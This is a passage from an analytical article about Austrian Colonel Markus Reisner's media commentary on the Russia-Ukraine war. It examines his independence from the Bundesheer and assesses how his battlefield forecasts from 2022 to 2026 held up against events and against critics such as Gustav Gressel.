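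Rösli is too strict about forecasts. An analyst who never says what he expects can't be proved wrong, and a public that has to decide about weapons deliveries needs some idea of what is likely to happen. The better rule is to separate what the evidence shows from what the analyst guesses. This is harder for Reisner because, as a serving officer, he may see classified assessments that he can't cite, and his viewers can't tell whether those assessments have influenced him.

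### From the army's channel to television

According to Rösli, guests like Reisner become regulars because editors often choose the evening's subject at short notice and need someone who is available at once, isn't afraid of the camera and speaks clearly. The presenter rarely knows enough to challenge the guest. Guests who do well are invited back, and the more often they appear, the more the audience takes them for experts. Most of Reisner's competitors were former correspondents or academics without military training, whereas he had commanded soldiers, held two doctorates and had been practising short answers since the first day of the war.

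He is also good at making the military situation easy to picture. In July 2025, on *ZiB 2*, the late evening news of the Austrian broadcaster ORF, he compared Russia's forces to a predator with one claw in northern Ukraine, one in the south and its teeth in the Donbas. He said Patriot missiles would not stop the mass drone attacks because a Russian drone costs about 20,000 euros and a Patriot missile four million. The presenter, Armin Wolf, had opened the interview by saying that hardly anyone knew as much about this war as Reisner, a generous introduction that fits Rösli's point about presenters.

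Many viewers in Germany know Reisner from the public broadcaster ZDF. In ZDFheute's *Oberst Reisner*, the presenter introduces him by his rank and his post at the academy. She first asks whether Russia's use of the Oreshnik missile is a sign of strength or weakness, and Reisner begins by summarising events, as he apparently usually does on the programme. The Austrian news magazine *profil* and the Swiss newspaper *20 Minuten* have also interviewed him.

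More than four years into the war, media demand for Reisner had hardly fallen. The army newsletter of 22 May 2026 lists podcasts with *Die Presse* and *Der Standard*, an interview in the *Tiroler Tageszeitung* and his weekly interview about the front for the German broadcaster n-tv. The Bundesheer's *ÖBH-News 14. August 2026* (2026) lists another n-tv interview and one with *Die Welt*.

Reisner gives fewer interviews than the number of articles suggests, though. The South Tyrolean news site STOL based an article on a conversation he had with the Austrian news agency APA at a conference in the Wachau, and the piece in the *Tiroler Tageszeitung* has the same headline. So one conversation evidently supplied outlets in two countries. Heute's *Künftig werden die Menschen mehr Angst haben* (2026) probably reused an interview too. It appeared in mid-August and covers the drone attack in Leipzig,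 which Reisner had just discussed with n-tv.

*Heute*, a Viennese tabloid, ran at least eight articles on Reisner's views in under five months, from *Selbst Putin kann das nicht mehr verschweigen!* (2026) at the end of June to *Reisner knallhart* (2026) in mid-November. Some deal with a single event, such as the Russian drone strike on a train from Kyiv to Warsaw in *Können euch jederzeit treffen* (2026). The headlines are more dramatic than a briefing and alternate between extremes. The July headline of *Putin läuft Zeit davon* (2026) was that time was running out for Putin, while the November headline was that Ukraine was not doing well at all. Both can be true in a war of attrition, but people who only see the headlines will probably think he keeps changing his mind.

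### For the army or for himself?

Reisner is a serving officer of a neutral state, and he comments on the war on his employer's channel. The ministry is not known to have said whether he speaks for the army, so readers have to infer this from how he and the army behave.

Reisner describes himself as a military man ("Ich bin ein Militär"), words that *20 Minuten* used as the headline of its March 2024 interview with him. In his December 2023 interview with tagesschau.de, he called the situation serious "from a neutral perspective", then said that the West must either do more for Ukraine or admit that it would not. He seems to mean neutral about the facts, since he is open about which side is in the right. In his text for Ukrinform, he called the invasion illegal and found it tragic that the West was apparently unwilling to help Ukraine recover its lost territory.

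Some of Reisner's public remarks go well beyond military analysis, and a diplomat would not make them without permission, though Austrian neutrality doesn't forbid officers to have an opinion about an invasion. In Heute's *Donald Trump will Ukraine zur Kapitulation zwingen* (2026), he said that Washington was giving the impression of wanting to force Ukraine to capitulate. Heute's headline presented that impression as fact. In November he described Europe as a dwarf in security policy.

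The army seems happy with him. Its communications directorate circulates his interviews, and the Bundesheer newsletter of May 2026 even summarised his main points, including that a frozen conflict or negotiations were more realistic than reconquering all occupied territory. It didn't label this as a personal opinion. The same newsletters also promote interviews with Colonel Matthias Wasinger, Lieutenant Colonel Christoph Göd and the Iran specialist Walter Posch.

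The army has also stood up for him. When a columnist in the *Kronen Zeitung* called him a "practising skinhead" because of his shaved head, the army considered legal action. It dropped the idea after the publisher and the editor-in-chief apologised, according to a *Der Standard* article reprinted in translation in a hostile blog post, *Russia is 'Like a Predator', Col. Reisner Analyses™*.

That post, from July 2025, is also the sharpest attack on his position. It calls Austria "ostensibly neutral" and presents Reisner as serving interests other than Austria's. He sits on the board of the Clausewitz Network, which is based at the German armed forces' staff college in Hamburg, and the blogger concludes from this that he belongs to the leadership circles of a NATO army. That doesn't follow, because the network is a non-profit association where civilians and soldiers discuss strategy, and a board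 seat gives him no place in the German chain of command. The complaint that ORF didn't mention the seat is fairer, since viewers could have judged its importance for themselves.

Reisner's employer, the Austrian Bundesheer, is a more obvious source of bias than any German network. It wants money and recruits, and Reisner told APA that Austria has to catch up on satellites and drone defence. He may well be right, but the Bundesheer benefits when the public hears this from a trusted colonel. Since he believes such appearances help with recruiting, he presumably sees them partly as work for the Bundesheer.

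Most likely, Reisner chooses his own words and the army approves his commentary as a whole rather than each judgement. Viewers can hardly be expected to make that distinction. Rösli observed that the public associates experts at the Swiss military academy with their employer even when they don't speak in its name. The connection is much closer for Reisner, whose briefings appear on the army's channel.

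## What he has said about the war and how it held up

Reisner has been right about the state of the front more often than about what would happen next. In most of his judgements, he argues that the side with more resources eventually wins a war of attrition. Ukraine can't replace its losses by itself, so in his view the West must either give it enough or say openly that it will not.

### Mariupol and the Donbas, April 2022

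On 16 April 2022, as Ukraine was bracing for a Russian offensive in the Donbas, Reisner wrote that it had already begun. In answers that SPARTANAT published, he cited a change in Russian tactics. Troops now shelled Ukrainian positions heavily before advancing, at about 1.5 kilometres an hour, at four points from which they might encircle the defenders. President Volodymyr Zelensky announced the start of the offensive two days later.

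Reisner expected the bulk of the Russian forces to follow after a breakthrough. The Russians did break through at Popasna in May. By early July they had taken Sievierodonetsk and Lysychansk, but they never closed the big encirclement.

He was right that Mariupol was nearly lost, since its last defenders surrendered about a month later. But he wrongly predicted that the Azov Regiment would fight to the end, writing that its members had no alternative. In Militär Aktuell's version, they expected certain death in captivity because the Russians regarded them as Nazis. That fear was reasonable, and dozens of prisoners from Mariupol died in an explosion at the Olenivka camp in July. However, the regiment surrendered on orders from Kyiv, and Russia exchanged more than a hundred of its members in September.

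Reisner made one real forecast that day, that the heavy weapons promised by the West, such as self-propelled howitzers, would not arrive in time. He was roughly right. American towed guns came within weeks, but the first German self-propelled ones reached Ukraine only in late June. The weapons mattered later, in September, when Ukraine drove the Russians out of most of the Kharkiv region in two weeks and freed about 6,000 square kilometres. LibMod, a Berlin think tank, gave part of the credit to modern Western weapons.

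### The ceasefire that didn't come

After Ukraine's victories at Kharkiv and Kherson, many people in the West expected more. Reisner was more sceptical in his text for the first anniversary of the invasion, in February 2023, which SPARTANAT also published. Russia had shortened and fortified its front over the winter. He estimated that it had about 400,000 soldiers in the war, twice as many as a year earlier, and its factories were making more tanks, guided shells and drones despite the sanctions. He thought Russia could launch a big offensive but didn't need to, because constant small attacks would wear Ukraine down. The attacks on Bakhmut were already using up reserves that Ukraine needed for an offensive towards Melitopol.

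Reisner then forecast that if Ukraine failed to break through, losses and dwindling ammunition could force it to accept a ceasefire by the middle or end of 2023, like the one in Korea in 1953.

Ukraine did fail to break through. *Russia's War against Ukraine* (2023), a series of weekly reports in the journal *Osteuropa*, recorded that the counteroffensive had failed and that both armies were losing men and equipment with no prospect of substantial success. But no ceasefire followed in 2023 or the next two years. The Korean comparison should have made Reisner more cautious about the date, because the front there barely moved for two years before the armistice.

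His view of the West's options held up better. He said the West could either give Ukraine everything it needed to win a war of attrition, far more than it had sent so far, or let Russia leave the war without losing face, probably by freezing the front, even against Ukraine's will. He called the second option a defeat for the West and warned that a clear Russian victory might encourage Russia and China to go further. Few commentators were discussing a Russian victory so seriously at the time, and the failed summer offensive made his caution look justified.

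The same text contains a much weaker claim, that Ukraine's success at Kherson was probably the result of an agreement. Reisner returned to it in 2025 in *Ukraine: It's always about strategy*, an interview with the Ukrainian news site Strana. He said that in October 2022 the Americans feared Russia might use a tactical nuclear weapon and held very tense talks with Moscow, after which the Russians were able to withdraw their troops from Kherson. He admitted that many people see no connection, and he offered only the timing as evidence. Ukrainian rockets had already wrecked the bridges behind those troops, which explains the withdrawal without any deal.

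### From the Dnipro to "purgatory"

Reisner was more hopeful in autumn 2023, when Ukrainian troops crossed the Dnipro and held several bridgeheads on the southern bank. He called the success extremely important and thought it showed that Ukraine could regain momentum. *The Ukrainians were invisible to the Russians*, a translation in Aussiedlerbote of one of his weekly n-tv interviews, includes both this praise and his reservation that the bridgeheads were too weak for an advance south. The reservation proved more accurate, because the bridgeheads stayed too weak and Ukraine gave up the main one, at Krynky, the following summer.

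By December, when he gave tagesschau.de the "purgatory" interview, his tone had become more pessimistic. At New Year, after Russia had sent a record 90 drones in one night, he judged 2023 a military success for Russia, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Russians see last year as a success*. This assessment of the past year was correct, as Russia had stopped the counteroffensive and was attacking again.

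The next few months came close to a test of his argument. The US Congress held up a large aid package until April 2024, and Ukraine ran short of shells and lost Avdiivka in February. Fewer supplies led to lost ground, as he had said they would, though Ukraine was also short of soldiers. The historian Klaus Gestwa, writing for Bavaria's civic education agency (BLZ), found that large parts of the Ukrainian army were worn out by the end of 2024 and that more and more soldiers were deserting.

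### Kursk

In August 2024, Ukrainian troops crossed the border into Russia's Kursk region. Vindobona, an English-language news site in Vienna, reported ten days later that Reisner considered the offensive bold but risky. That was a sensible first reaction, but it would have been consistent with almost any outcome.

His explanation to Strana the following spring is much more useful. He said Russia had attacked towards Kharkiv in 2024 to draw Ukrainian reserves out of the Donbas, and Ukraine then tried to do the same to Russia at Kursk. Ukraine might also have captured the nuclear power plant there and exchanged it for the one at Enerhodar, which Russia occupies. The plan partly worked, because Russia had to use troops it had prepared for Kharkiv, and the first invasion of Russian territory since the Second World War was a psychological blow. But the main purpose was to draw Russian units out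 of the Donbas, and Russia moved only a few. Reisner called the operation an act of desperation and asked what other options the Ukrainian command had.

This is a fair verdict. By the time of the interview Ukraine was losing its last ground in the region. He gets the order of events wrong only when he mentions the critics who wanted those troops in the Donbas. The Russian breakthrough at Ocheretyne, which opened the way to Pokrovsk, came in April 2024, so troops sent to Kursk in August could not have prevented it, though they might have slowed what followed. In the autumn Reisner said the Russians were five or six kilometres from Pokrovsk and working around its sides, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Wuhledar serves as a perilous location for Ukrainians*. The fighting for the city lasted more than a year after that.

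### The argument about attrition

Reisner makes the argument most fully in the Strana interview. He calls Western aid Ukraine's "centre of gravity", the strategist Carl von Clausewitz's term for the source of strength on which everything else depends. Ukraine can't rebuild its forces alone because Russia has bombed its factories and power stations, and he cites a Ukrainian minister's figure of about 80 per cent of critical energy infrastructure destroyed or badly damaged. Russia, meanwhile, gets electronic parts from China, drones from Iran and about three million shells a year from North Korea, and India buys its raw materials.

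Ground gained or lost therefore matters less than most people think. Reisner argues that an army that runs out of men or ammunition can collapse very quickly, so he considers it a misunderstanding to calculate, as some commentators did, that Russia would need a century to reach Lviv at its current pace. He made the same point to the Swiss newspaper NZZ in April 2025. Fakti's *Austrian officer* (2025), a Bulgarian report on that interview, quotes him as saying that Russia could hold out for another two or three years and that the real question was how long Ukraine could. He said the Russians felt as they had in April 1945 on the Seelow Heights, looking towards Berlin.

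An obvious objection is that the West is far richer than Russia. *Russlands Krieg gegen die Ukraine*, a 2024 policy brief from the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), accepted that Russia had the upper hand at the time but argued that it could not win a real arms race with the West. Reisner responds by pointing to prices and political will. A shell costs 800 to 1,200 euros in Russia and 8,000 to 10,000 in Europe, so the same money buys Russia roughly seven to twelve times as many. He proposes taking funds from climate and social budgets, but doubts that voters would welcome this. He also says that Britain nationalised its arms companies after the shell crisis of 1915. In fact, Britain mostly put private firms under state control and built state factories alongside them, but the example still shows that a government can force up production.

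The argument explains the crisis of early 2024 and the importance of air defence, but it does much less to explain why Ukraine was still holding the front in late 2026. In 2023 Reisner wrote that the West had "only two options", but Western governments chose a third, giving Ukraine enough to keep fighting but not enough to win. He regards that as the worst choice, and he may be right, but it lasted far longer than he suggested it could.

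The argument is also hard to refute. A stable front doesn't count against a claim that collapse can come at any moment, and the figures on losses and reserves that could test it are secret.

Reisner did make one testable forecast to Strana. He did not expect a major Russian offensive in 2025 but thought Russia might try to cross the border of the Dnipropetrovsk region, because headlines with "Dnipro" in them would alarm people who don't follow the war closely. Russia announced in June that its troops had crossed into the region. He was also right about that spring's talks in Istanbul, which he dismissed in 112.ua's *Russia expects the exhaustion effect on Ukraine* as a façade to buy time. He added that the Russian army, though creeping forward, was still far from its original goals.

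### 2026: from the refineries to the November warning

In 2025 Reisner thought that Ukraine's drone strikes on Russia were too infrequent to do lasting harm. He changed his mind in 2026. According to STOL, he told APA in May that Ukraine had made enormous progress with long-range drones, partly through work with European companies, and had finally carried the war into Russia.

By June the drones were regularly hitting refineries, supply routes and targets in Crimea. In Heute's *Oberst Markus Reisner warnt vor übersehener Gefahr* (2026) he warned against disregarding Russia's nuclear threats. A few weeks earlier he had told ZDFheute that Russia shows off its missiles when things go badly at the front, and that the two Oreshniks it had just fired did no more damage than 36 ordinary attack drones would have. But he also thought the Americans had been right to take the nuclear danger of autumn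 2022 seriously. Russia had not used a nuclear weapon by mid-November. It answered with more conventional air attacks, and in July Reisner spoke of a new level of escalation.

The Russian summer ground offensive he had forecast in April went badly. In July the Kremlin announced the capture of Kostiantynivka, the southern entrance to Ukraine's belt of fortified cities in the Donbas, but the city was still contested, according to Heute's *Das ist eine entscheidende Wendung in diesem Konflikt* (2026). A Russian pincer attack in the northern Donbas failed in September, according to n-tv's *Die Botschaft der Russen lautet* (2026).

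Then Ukraine attacked near Lyman, in an operation called Vivaldi. Reisner said in Heute's *Fläche so groß wie Wien! Ukraine drängt Russen zurück* (2026) that Ukraine used drones to cut the Russian supply routes, along with electronic warfare and small assault teams. Ground robots also played an important part, he told Niemeyer (2026), in *Das Patt in der Todeszone ist überwindbar*. The title, a quotation from him, means "The stalemate in the death zone can be overcome". This was a clear change of view from May, when he told ZDFheute that neither army had the means to get through this zone, which was by then 50 kilometres wide.

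He was right to revise his opinion, though Vivaldi did not become a breakthrough. Ukraine regained an area about the size of Vienna, well under one per cent of what Russia occupied, and Russia built a new defensive line behind it. Reisner was already worrying in Heute's *Der Druck nimmt zu* (2026) about whether Ukraine could keep its own troops supplied under drone attack.

By 10 October he was describing a stalemate again. He told ORF that time was running out for both sides and that the chance of a ceasefire was higher than ever, according to Heute's *Läuft die Zeit davon* (2026). He had given his reasoning in May, when he said that neither army could win on the ground, so each was trying to force a decision from the air before the war did lasting damage to its own economy. On 19 October he sounded less hopeful. He told Petersen (2026), in *Paradoxerweise war die Chance auf einen Waffenstillstand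 nie so groß wie jetzt*, that Donald Trump seemed to be dropping Ukraine and that he now feared a peace dictated by Russia. At the end of the month he told Heute that Trump wanted a quick ceasefire and was putting more pressure on Kyiv to get one.

There was still no ceasefire by mid-November, but a few weeks is too short a time to judge a statement about chances. The second option he described in February 2023 was a front frozen against Ukraine's wishes, which he expected if Washington lost the will to continue. The American pressure closely resembles that option. That forecast is probably his best long-range judgement, although he got the date wrong by about three years.

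In November he said in Heute that Ukraine was "not doing well at all". He also described very heavy Russian losses. In Heute's *Oberst Reisner erklärt Russlands schockierende Taktik* (2026) he estimated that eight or nine out of every ten soldiers in a Russian assault were killed, and said that Russia used these men as bait for the Ukrainian defenders. Outsiders can't check this figure. His bleak view of Ukraine's position probably has more to do with air defence and American support. In May he had warned that the coming winter would be harder for Ukraine than the last unless it got new interceptor missiles over the summer, and by August they had still not arrived.

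### Drones and electronic warfare

Reisner thinks drones have saved Ukraine's front because they fill the gaps between its positions. He told Strana that Ukrainian battalions were at 30 to 75 per cent of their full strength of roughly 500 soldiers, and that a brigade with four exhausted battalions might have to hold 30 kilometres. Drones can find and attack Russians who slip through, so he speaks of a "transparent battlefield". But he doesn't expect any advantage to last. Western cruise missiles did spectacular damage at first but much less as Russia learned to disable them, and for a time Russia also produced many times more drones than Ukraine, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Ukrainians are "beset by swarms of drones"*. The academy in Wiener Neustadt has rebuilt several Ukrainian drones to show its cadets how simple and effective they are.

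### Hybrid attacks on Europe

Reisner doesn't expect Russian tanks in central Europe, because he thinks an invasion would unite the Europeans at once. He told Strana in 2025 that Russia would rather continue a hybrid war to weaken Europeans' will to fight. He made an exception for the Baltic states, saying NATO would fall apart if its members refused to defend them. In September 2026 he still expected sabotage and drones more than a massive invasion, and in Heute's *Die aktuellen Angriffe sind nur ein Vorgeschmack* (2026) he called the attacks so far a foretaste. Events have mostly matched his forecast. There was a drone attack in Leipzig in August, and in September a Russian drone hit a train just short of the Polish border. He read the train strike as a signal to Ukraine's Western supporters, which is plausible but can't be established from a single hit.

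### Criticism from both sides

Gustav Gressel, a researcher at the Austrian National Defence Academy, makes the most convincing case that Reisner is too pessimistic, though without naming him. In a March 2026 interview with Ukrinform, *As Long as Putin Believes He Can Win, Serious Talks Are Unlikely*, Gressel accepts that this is a war of attrition but denies that Ukraine must lose it. He argues that the outcome depends on whose fighting strength declines faster. He said that Russian units had fewer men than they reported, that their commanders had to keep attacking for political reasons, and that Russian manpower had an upper limit. Ukraine expected to build about 50,000 ground drones in 2026, up from 12,000 the year before.

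Gressel expected the autumn to show whether Russia could still sustain an offensive. The failed pincer attack and the Ukrainian gains at Lyman fit Gressel's cautious optimism better than Reisner's warnings of sudden collapse. STOL had also reported Ukrainian gains east of Zaporizhzhia in February, after Russian troops lost access to the Starlink satellite network. The two Austrians agree on much else, including the shortage of Patriot missiles and the danger of the next winter. Gressel was more pessimistic than Reisner about a ceasefire and expected no serious negotiations as long as Putin believed in a military victory.

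Reisner is not known to have answered Gressel, but his interviews suggest how he might. He told Strana that the West was still not entirely honest with itself and that somebody had to say that its sanctions and tanks had not stopped Russia. He thinks good news from the front tempts Europeans to do too little. This is a fair reason to speak bluntly, but it doesn't make a gloomy forecast more accurate. He also doubts a Ukrainian victory for a demographic reason. He told APA that Ukraine would really have to mobilise its 18- to 25-year-olds, and that they are the country's future.

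The opposite complaint, that he is too hostile to Russia, comes mainly from bloggers and is much weaker. *Russia is 'Like a Predator', Col. Reisner Analyses™* objects that he ignores the years before 2022 and NATO's enlargement, and compares civilian deaths in Ukraine with the higher number in Gaza. Neither point shows that he misjudged the front or the air attacks. The blogger agrees with him on the military question in that interview, whether Patriot missiles could stop the swarms of Russian drones. The objection to "predator" is more reasonable, since the word expresses a moral judgement as well as a military one.

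As far as is known, he has not publicly answered the blog either. But he has also criticized some Western claims about Russia. He told Strana that Europeans hear both that Russian soldiers are drunk and running away and that Russia will attack Europe within three to ten years, and he called this contradiction propaganda. Asked whether such an attack was possible, he said "who knows".
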